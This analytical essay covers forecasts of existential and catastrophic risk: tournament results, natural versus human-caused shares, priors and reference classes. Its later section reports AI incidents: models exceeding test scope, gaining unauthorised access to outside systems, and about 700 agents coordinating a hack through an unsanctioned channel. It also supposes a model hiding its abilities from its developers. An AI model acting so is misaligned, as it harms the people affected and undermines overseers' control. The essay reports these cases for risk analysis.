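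Many people who give high estimates of existential risk also believe that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that they can hold both views only if the danger is temporary, and that the arguments for this are too weak unless they appeal to AI. In the discussion under the paper, a reader describes a model of economic growth in which the danger passes. The model assumes that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough for this to happen, but that assumption is most of what Thorstad doubts.

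Ord hopes that new norms, treaties and institutions will bring lasting safety over several decades. The search for large asteroids shows that governments can respond to a danger not known to have killed anyone. But Ord is not very optimistic about repeating that success, because astronomers were unusually lucky. While they were seeking support, a comet struck Jupiter and left a mark about the size of Earth, and two Hollywood films on the subject followed. COVID-19 was a far more direct warning, but by Ord's account it united people for only a few months.

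## How do forecasters divide the risk between nature and people?

Ord's table gives one person's judgement. The largest attempt to collect such estimates from many people is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts took part. Some experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others studied existential risk more generally.

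### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Participants in the four-stage tournament began by forecasting alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and later merged the teams so that the two sides could argue with each other. Participants could revise their forecasts during the tournament. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones.

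The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best got the highest scores. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive written arguments.

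Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, which helps only if the group is right. Hadshar reports that participants with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

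### How much of the risk is natural?

The organisers used the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe and defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table shows the superforecasters' median estimates.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
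| Other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

AI experts were far more worried about AI, with medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

The question about non-human causes left out diseases. Someone who treats its answer as the whole of natural risk gets a natural share of

0.05 / 9.05 = 0.6%.

With natural pathogens included, the share is

(0.05 + 1) / 9.05 = 12%.

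The choice of label for these diseases therefore changes the answer about twentyfold. They are natural under the trigger rule, so 12% is the better figure. The 0.6% figure leaves out the natural danger that superforecasters considered by far the most likely.

Counting diseases as natural raises the natural share of extinction risk only from 0.4% to 0.6%. Superforecasters thought that a natural pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity but almost certainly not everyone. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates gives roughly one extinction for every 560 catastrophes from natural pathogens, every 54 from nuclear weapons and every 6 from AI.

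These shares are approximate because the medians for separate causes may not add up to the median for the total. Suppose one forecaster gives war 1% and AI 9%, another gives war 9% and AI 1%, and a third gives 1% to each. The median is 1% for each risk, but the forecasters' totals are about 10%, 10% and 2%, so the median total is about 10%. In the tournament, the medians for separate causes add up to 7.98% for catastrophe and 0.47% for extinction, which is less than half of the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause. Dividing by these sums instead would raise the natural share to 13% for catastrophe and 1.3% for extinction.

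Experts attributed a smaller share of catastrophic risk to nature than superforecasters did, although the two groups' estimates of natural risk were similar. The experts' median estimates were 0.85% for a catastrophe from natural pathogens, 0.09% for one from other non-human causes and 20% for one from any cause. The two natural risks add up to 0.94%, close to the superforecasters' 1.05%, but they make up 5% of the experts' total, compared with 12% of the superforecasters'. This difference is almost entirely due to the experts' higher estimate of human-caused risk. Ord's estimates follow the same pattern. Excluding diseases, his estimate of natural existential risk is a little over twice the superforecasters' estimate of natural extinction risk, while his total is about 17 times theirs.

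The superforecasters' estimates of natural risk also fit the geological and fossil records fairly well. With diseases included, their forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.3 million a year, close to the rate at which other hominin species died out. Their 0.05% for catastrophes from other natural causes is harder to judge. If super-eruptions occur on average every 17,000 years, the chance of one by 2100 is about 0.46%, so the 0.05% forecast implies that no more than about one in nine would kill a tenth of humanity.

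### The share at a lower threshold

Nature accounts for more of the danger when the death threshold is lower. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance that each of several causes would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far below the scale of a global catastrophe. The group gave 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 10% for AI, 2.2% for biological weapons, 1% for volcanoes, 0.02% for asteroids, and 21% for "the unexpected", meaning anything not on its list.

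A natural pandemic is about as likely as a war to cause deaths on this scale. An exact natural share is impossible to calculate because the categories overlap. If one side in a world war used a biological weapon that an AI had invented, the deaths would count under war, AI and biological weapons.

The group's forecasters showed how they got from history to their estimates. One counted four pandemics of sufficient size in the past 100 years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. At a rate of 4% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is

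1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 = 34%.

The group settled on 22%, partly because treatments have improved. For war, one forecaster started from the two world wars of the past century, which gives 18% a decade. Another used data from 1400 to 2000 and got 21.5%.

Even a long record does not always give a single base rate. For a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, fitting a curve to recent storms gives a probability of 0.7% a decade, while counting the years since 1859 gives between 4% and 11%, depending on the formula. Still, having a historical record seems to have reduced disagreement among forecasters. Individual forecasts ranged from 10% to 30% for natural pandemics and from 20% to 40% for war, but from 1% to 40% for AI.

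### From plague records to forecasts

Participants in the 2022 tournament also started from past epidemics. One question was about a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which the 1918 influenza probably did and COVID-19 did not. Teams usually put the historical rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and most often between 0.3% and 0.35%. They disagreed about which centuries to include and how far to trust the older death tolls. At 0.3% a year, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 is

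1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 = 21%.

The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, about a sixth of the base rate, and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%. Most participants expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep deaths well below historical levels. They also listed dangers that had grown, such as faster travel, changing land use and an ageing population. But they often didn't say how much weight each consideration deserved, so their arguments give reasons for a forecast below the base rate without justifying one as low as a sixth of it.

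Forecasters have much less history to draw on for engineered pathogens. Participants disagreed about whether to count attempted attacks, suspected laboratory leaks and near misses. Most counted only events that would have met the question's exact terms, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. Few concluded that there was no risk. Many expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, though they disagreed about how hard it would still be to make one both deadly and contagious. Many also doubted that governments would want a weapon they could not aim.

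The next table gives the median chance by 2100 at each scale of harm.

| Deaths from a single pathogen | Superforecasters: natural | Superforecasters: engineered | Biorisk experts: natural | Biorisk experts: engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity | 3.63% | 4% | 8.14% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.8% | 0.85% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

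Both groups thought natural and engineered pathogens were about equally likely to kill 1% of humanity. The experts thought engineered pathogens were 3.5 times as likely as natural ones to kill 10%, and 100 times as likely to kill everyone. This fits the argument that a designer, unlike evolution, can aim for lethality.

The experts' other answers fit less well. Williams reports that their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. The experts may have answered each question separately, or they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

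The lower two rows of the table come from a separate survey, because the institute's funders feared that open discussion of such pathogens might give people dangerous ideas. The organisers ran this survey before and after the tournament, and both groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from natural pathogens fell about tenfold between the two. People dropping out does not explain the change, so estimates this small are evidently not very stable.

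### Why history did not settle the argument about AI

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so participants had no comparable record to start from. Some sceptics still applied a base rate, arguing that killing even a tenth of humanity is very difficult and, judging by history, very unlikely. They also pointed out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. The more worried participants replied that AI had recently improved faster than experts predicted. The two sides disagreed about which past cases AI resembles, and counting those cases more carefully could not resolve that.

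Much of the argument was about an advanced AI's abilities and goals. Sceptics noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes. Others replied that an AI might try to stop people from shutting it down, use up resources that humans need, or develop weapons nobody has thought of. Leaving out the few who gave exactly zero, the lowest 5% of superforecasters and AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and the highest 5% put it at 37% or more.

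Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked both groups for the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They defined this as AI that could cheaply replace human labour. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

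The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Such questions may be hard to find, because the tournament participants who were most and least worried about AI had given surprisingly similar answers to 45 short-term questions.

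When the organisers asked superforecasters and experts how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. They may have thought that AI safety was underfunded in 2022, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

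### Recruitment, effort and wording

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, part of a movement in which many people consider preventing extinction a priority. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. Only seven of the 14 answered the final survey, so their 1% estimate for extinction from an engineered pathogen is the median of seven answers.

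Readers and former participants also discussed uneven dropout in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and so more likely to expect a catastrophe. This is plausible, but nobody measured it. A participant recalled spending 90 minutes on one pandemic question, waiting more than a week for replies and struggling through other people's hasty notes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, which these conditions may help explain.

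A more basic problem is that the form of a question can change the answer. The institute also surveyed members of the public, and their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, according to a reader who pointed out the passage in the full report. A drop that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. One of the institute's employees replied to the reader that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

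The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. But the examples of very unlikely events shown with the odds question may also have pulled respondents' answers down. Either way, surveys of the public are almost useless for estimating the level of extinction risk.

The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who use probabilities all the time and gave answers as low as 0.0018%, and for the many experts who had formed their views before the tournament. But a much smaller effect could still matter, since even a thousandth of a millionfold difference is a factor of 1,000. It could also distort the natural share of the risk. If percentages discourage people from going far below 1%, they inflate the smallest risks most, and the smallest extinction risks are the natural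 ones.

### What the first results showed

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and the results of three language model tests, the probabilities given to the actual outcomes averaged 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

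The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and carbon removal. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about carbon removal, where both groups expected too much. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change.

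The errors about AI are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates for 2100, because those estimates partly assumed slow progress. Their own answers give a rough guide to how much, since their extinction estimate was a little over four times as high when they assumed general AI by 2070. If their estimate for an AI catastrophe also quadrupled, from 2.13% to about 8.5%, the total would rise to about 15% and the natural share would fall from 12% to 7%.

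But the results do not show which side is right about the danger. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill a tenth of humanity. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. The four AI results are also closely related, so they provide weaker evidence than four independent tests would.

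Waiting until 2030 may not do much to settle the disagreement either. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, and AI experts gave 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.99% chance and AI experts 99.65%, so it will be practically no evidence for either view. The 2030 questions will be more useful for judging how fast AI improves.

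### AI and human-caused epidemics

In its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly risk of a much smaller event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. If people caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, which probably killed more than 100,000 people, that estimate is low compared with the historical rate of about 1.2% a year, based on one such event since 1945.

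The experts raised their estimate to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5%. But the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would help amateurs more than o3 did, in which case they would want to revise the 1.5% as well.

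Safeguards changed the experts' estimates nearly as much as AI did. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to model epidemics started deliberately by a lone attacker. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, this increase causes an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

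Natural epidemics are still the larger danger at this scale. Samotsvety puts the chance of a natural pandemic that kills at least a million people in a year at 22% a decade, or about 2.5% a year. That is higher than the experts' 1.5%, even though the experts' figure includes much smaller events. The 12,000 additional deaths are about 0.5% of the 2.5 million a year that the Center for Global Development expects on average from respiratory epidemics. For the worst cases, however, the experts in the 2022 tournament thought engineered pathogens were far more dangerous than natural ones.

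### Forecasts from 2026

*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute had to revise its first report after a reader showed that it had misdescribed a question about other people's judgements, so even specialists in forecasting still have trouble with wording.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of a global catastrophe, using the same threshold as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios, one with slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and one with rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

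| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

The experts put the risk from all causes by 2100 at 15% under rapid progress. The institute did not divide the third of that risk not attributed to AI between nature and people, so the natural share could be anywhere up to 33%. If natural risk is about 1%, as both groups thought in 2022, its share is about 7% under rapid progress. Under slow progress, AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, so the total is near 7%. The same 1% natural risk would then be near 16% of the total, more than double its share under rapid progress.

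Experts disagreed about AI's share of the risk partly because they classified the same catastrophes differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear attack, for example, one expert might attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons.

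In 2022, AI experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The 2026 panel gave 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), even though AI had improved faster than the earlier experts expected. The two groups were made up of different people, and the 2026 figure may be lower simply because fewer of the new panel's members came from organisations concerned with existential risk.

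Other recent assessments compare dangers without putting numbers on how much of the risk comes from nature and how much from people. Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that a Lancet commission identified nuclear war and malicious use of AI as the threats that could end humanity before 2100. Both are human-caused, but identifying them as possible doesn't show how likely they are.

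Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also published weekly forecasts by a group of AI models, covering catastrophic risk from AI, from biology and from all causes. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short reason for its probability, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on questions with known answers. They can update their forecasts far more often than a human panel can, but accuracy on short-range questions is no better a guide to how well they forecast risk to 2100 than it is for the people in the tournament.

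## How should past disasters inform the starting estimate for advanced AI?

A forecast of AI risk has to start from some number, and past disasters are an obvious place to look for one. The simplest method is to pool them, which means counting every global catastrophe, whatever its cause, and dividing by the number of years. Suppose that this gives one catastrophe per 1,000 years, and that disease caused all of them. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one in the 74 years to 2100 is

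1 − (1 − 0.001)^74 = 7%.

If medicine has since cut the rate fivefold, the chance falls from 7% to only 1.5%. Neither number measures the risk from AI. A forecaster who uses 7% as the starting estimate for AI assumes that it is as dangerous as plague was before modern medicine, while using 1.5% requires the stranger assumption that medical advances such as vaccines also reduce the risk from AI.

### A separate rate for each cause

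It is better to estimate each cause separately, let its rate change over time, and combine the results at the end. A list of causes can miss some. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on humanity's long record of survival. Humanity has no such record with new technologies, so a forecaster has to add an entry for unlisted dangers, as Ord and Samotsvety both did.

When the yearly rate varies, the chance of getting through a period depends on the sum of the rates over all its years:

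chance of no event = e^(−sum of yearly rates).

Suppose a new technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. If that annual chance stays constant, the risk over 74 years is about 0.7%. If it grows by 5% a year, the risk is about 7%. A first decade without a catastrophe would not help tell these two cases apart, because the chance of a catastrophe in those ten years is about 0.1% in both.

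Causes can also make one another worse. Suppose that the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 is 1.5% from disease, 3% from war and 2% from AI. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.985 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 6.4%.

Now suppose that there is a 20% chance of a great war and that only such a war could produce the 3%. Suppose also that the war would raise AI risk from 2% to 8% because governments would rush untested systems into use. The overall AI risk becomes 3.2%, and the total rises to 7.4%. The numbers are invented, but a pooled count of past disasters could not reveal such an effect, since no past war involved advanced AI.

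### When nothing has happened yet

The difficult step is choosing a rate for a cause with no past events. Dividing zero events by any number of years gives a rate of zero, but hardly anyone thinks an event is impossible merely because it has not happened. Engineers face the same problem with equipment that has never failed. Atwood (2014), in *Zero-failure data*, describes three ways to deal with it: make a deliberately pessimistic estimate, borrow data from similar equipment, or break the system into parts that have a record of failures. People who estimate AI risk use all three, but unlike engineers, they usually cannot check the answer later.

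The pessimistic estimate often starts from a weak prior, a starting belief that adds as little information as possible. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior. INL's *Distributions*, a technical guide from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that it works as if half an event had already happened in zero years of observation. After *n* years with no events, the average estimate of the yearly rate is therefore 0.5/*n*. The chance of a first event in the next *m* years is

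1 − (n / (n + m))^0.5.

For the years to 2100, *m* is 74. The result depends almost entirely on when one starts counting.

| Start of the count | Quiet years | Chance of a first event by 2100 (Jeffreys) | Same, if the first-year chance was 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modern humans | 200,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 28% | 0.7% |
| AI as a research field, 1956 | 70 | 30% | 0.7% |
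| Deep learning's breakthrough, 2012 | 14 | 60% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 77% | 0.7% |

The 0.02% estimate treats some 200,000 years without AI as if they had been successful tests of it, so it is not a forecast of AI risk. A new bridge is no safer because the river went without a bridge for centuries. The 28% estimate is not a forecast of AI risk either, because it would be the same for Baum's example of ballpoint pens, which also date from 1945. Starting the record in 2022 seems more relevant to AI, but it raises the estimate to 77% only because the record is shorter.

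Other weak priors give different answers to the same question. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) recommend a formula with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5, which raises the 28% to 48%. They meant it to fix a problem with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in *N* trials a chance of 1/(*N* + 2) on the next trial. The rule works badly for stretches of time because the answer depends on how the time is divided into trials. Their example is a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while one who counts ten separate years gets 48%.

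Laplace's rule has long had critics, including the logician John Venn and the economist John Maynard Keynes, who both ridiculed it (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Forecasters of catastrophe still find it useful. According to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Ord presented it at a seminar there as a simple way to get a prior for unprecedented events.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, explains why rules like Laplace's usually overestimate the chance of something new. Laplace's rule gives every event a 50% chance of happening in its first year. It would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50% in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, though people had good reasons even then to think that was too high. The post proposes choosing the first-year chance from a relevant reference class. If that chance is 1/*M*, the yearly chance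 after *N* years without the event is about 1/(*N* + *M*).

The last column of the table applies this with *M* = 10,000. The choice between 1945, 1956, 2012 and 2022 then makes practically no difference, which is an improvement. But the answer is now little more than the starting assumption multiplied by 74. Four years without a disaster, or even 81, are far too few to correct a first-year chance of 1 in 10,000 if it is wrong. Sevilla and Erdil similarly warn that they expect their own formula to do especially badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

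These formulas all also assume a constant rate and independent events. INL states a further assumption, that no common cause produces several events at once. AI fits none of these assumptions well because its abilities are growing, developers change their systems after failures, and thousands of copies of one model can share the same flaw.

### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who takes the rate from a reference class has to choose the class. Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can classify the same event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens. Hájek argues that versions of the main rival theories have the same problem, including theories that treat probability as a degree of belief. A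 forecaster who calls the starting number a prior therefore still needs a reason to prefer 0.02% to 28%.

In other fields, large amounts of data can help. For example, an insurer with a million customers can find out whether age or address better predicts accidents. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AI more capable than people would be such a case.

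The table compares six classes that might be relevant. For classes counted in cases rather than years, it uses the matching Jeffreys formula, (*x* + 0.5)/(*k* + 1), where *x* is the number of bad outcomes and *k* is the number of cases.

| Reference class | What the record contains | What the count suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinctions | None in 200,000 years | 0.02% by 2100 |
| Global catastrophes | None, one or two in 2,000 years | 2–9% by 2100 |
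| Dangerous new technologies | No global catastrophe from 10 to 100 technologies | 0.5–5% per technology |
| Great wars | One war as large as the Second World War since 1823 | 34% by 2100 for another |
| More capable groups displacing weaker ones | At least three other kinds of human, all extinct | 38–88% per encounter |
| Failures of AI systems | Many incidents, no catastrophe | No usable rate |

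Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used human extinctions as the reference class for their limit on natural risk, and some sceptics about AI risk appeal to the same class more loosely. Killing everyone would be hard for an AI too, but an AI that wanted people dead might look for survivors, which asteroids and viruses do not do.

Sceptics about AI in the 2022 tournament based their argument on the record of global catastrophes. The number of past catastrophes depends on the definition. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anything in recorded history meets the requirement that the deaths occur within five years, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed people over decades. The Jeffreys formula gives about a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if there were none in 2,000 years, and 9% if there were two. This class includes harm on the right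 scale, but its clearest members are plagues, so using it repeats the mistake of estimating the danger from AI using disease.

People who think of AI as an ordinary technology prefer to start from the record of dangerous new technologies. They point out that earlier inventions, such as the internet, changed the economy less than enthusiasts predicted. No dangerous technology has yet caused a global catastrophe, but the estimated risk from the next one depends on how many technologies count as dangerous. A strict list of ten gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a loose list of a hundred gives 0.5%. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have to be counted as unfinished cases because they could still cause a catastrophe. No technology on either list could make its own plans, so the comparison with advanced AI is imperfect.

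The *Limitations* post suggests using all-out wars between the two most powerful countries to set a starting estimate for the chance of nuclear war. The table's 34% for great wars comes from Clauset's model, which assumes that the risk of war has not changed. It would be a mistake to use that figure for AI, because even the Second World War fell well short of a global catastrophe, and states at war are run by people, who can negotiate or surrender. Great wars are more useful for estimating how often governments will be under pressure to use AI recklessly.

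Researchers worried about advanced AI find the most natural comparison class to be **more capable groups displacing weaker ones**. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", because the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. At least three other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all are now extinct. If modern humans displaced all three, the formula gives 88%. If they displaced only one and the others died out for other reasons, it gives 38%.

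Three cases are a small sample, and people remember conquests better than the many times strong and weak groups coexisted. Modern humans also competed with Neanderthals for the same land and food, and had children with them. Companies train AI to follow instructions and can test it before release, whereas nobody designed *Homo sapiens* to be useful to Neanderthals. The reference class also applies only if AI becomes more capable than people and acts on its own aims, so the probability of those conditions must be estimated separately.

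Averaging the classes does not avoid the choice between them. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to the extinction record, which implies a 0.02% chance, and 10% to the displacement class, which implies a 50% chance. The ordinary average is 5%, almost all of it from the displacement class, so someone who thinks the gorilla comparison is probably wrong may still end up with a high estimate. Some forecasters prefer a geometric average because it limits the effect of extreme values. Here it gives 0.04%, less than a hundredth of the ordinary average.

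### Why minor incidents do not give a catastrophe rate

Failures of AI systems are more directly relevant to this estimate than other kinds of disaster. Several serious ones came to light in 2026, and they show how hard it is to estimate a rate even for a well-documented class of events.

In tests, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

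Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 of the company's own transcripts, which found three cases of models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases of similar severity.

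These counts give a rate of about 1 in 5 for the British tests, 1 in 47,000 for the first search and 1 in 120 million for the wider one. Part of this roughly 25-million-fold gap comes from what each investigation counted, because an unsanctioned action is a broader category than unauthorised access. Most of it comes from the denominator. A model with no hacking task and no internet connection has little opportunity to break into anything, so including millions of transcripts from these conditions lowers the rate without making the model safer.

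The four cases in Anthropic's records are not independent either. The same outside partner built all the tests in which they occurred, and each time a configuration error had connected the model to the internet while it was told that it was in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents reflected the configuration error more than misaligned goals, and that the company later backed away from that claim. The disagreement resembles the one about famines. The error was the trigger, as a drought might be, but the damage also depended on what the model did once it had access.

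An incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raises the question of what counts as one event. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. The roughly 700 agents involved were supposed to be isolated from one another, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) points out that they pursued goals they could not have achieved alone. A forecaster could record this as one failure or as 700. Counting it as one is more accurate for estimating how often such failures happen, because the agents acted together, but their coordination is what makes the incident worrying.

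The fraction of AI incidents that become catastrophes matters most, and even a perfect count of incidents would not reveal it. Suppose that AI agents cause 100 incidents a year. The yearly risk of a global catastrophe is 0.01% if each incident has a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming one, but about 10% if the chance is 1 in 1,000. None of the incidents so far came close to that scale, so we cannot use them to tell which fraction is right. The sizes of AI failures may have a heavy tail, as those of wars do, but nobody can estimate that tail from small events alone while the systems that cause them keep changing.

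The incidents are more useful as evidence about particular steps toward a catastrophe. They show that some models exceed their instructions, that agents can cooperate even when developers try to keep them apart, and that a company can take months to notice. They do not show whether future models will be inclined to cause serious harm or capable of it.

### A low prior or causal evidence?

Sceptics think a low prior should dominate until much stronger evidence arrives. Past predictions about both doom and AI have failed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most in the tournament, says in *The Extinction Tournament* that he can see why others were doubtful. Someone who followed the subject through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always predicted to be about 30 years away.

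This record deserves some weight, but it combines two kinds of prediction. Predictions that AI progress would disappoint have done badly since 2022. Predictions of disaster are harder to score, because someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster expects none nine times out of ten. If ten people each correctly give a 10% chance to a different disaster, and the disasters are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of them happens. Failed warnings count most heavily against people who were nearly certain, and a failed warning about overpopulation tells us very little about AI.

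Others argue that a new kind of agent has no precedent, so evidence about how AI works and what it does should count most. *The Extinction Tournament* gives some support to the claim about precedent, since superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about things that had never happened. But the lack of a precedent only widens the range of reasonable estimates, and a persuasive story can lead people to an estimate in that range as easily as a good argument can.

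The blogger tried to give weight to both approaches. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the tournament's estimates. He lowered it to between 20% and 25% because so many careful people disagreed, but did not lower it further because he found the sceptics' arguments weak. This is a reasonable approach, but others do not have to accept the resulting number.

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. It multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that someone starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance that advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe. Researchers then find that a leading model has been hiding its abilities and working against its developers. If there is a 50% chance of such a finding in a world heading for catastrophe and a 0.5% chance in a safe world,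 the ratio is 100, and the new odds are

(1/999) × 100 = 0.1, or a probability of about 9%.

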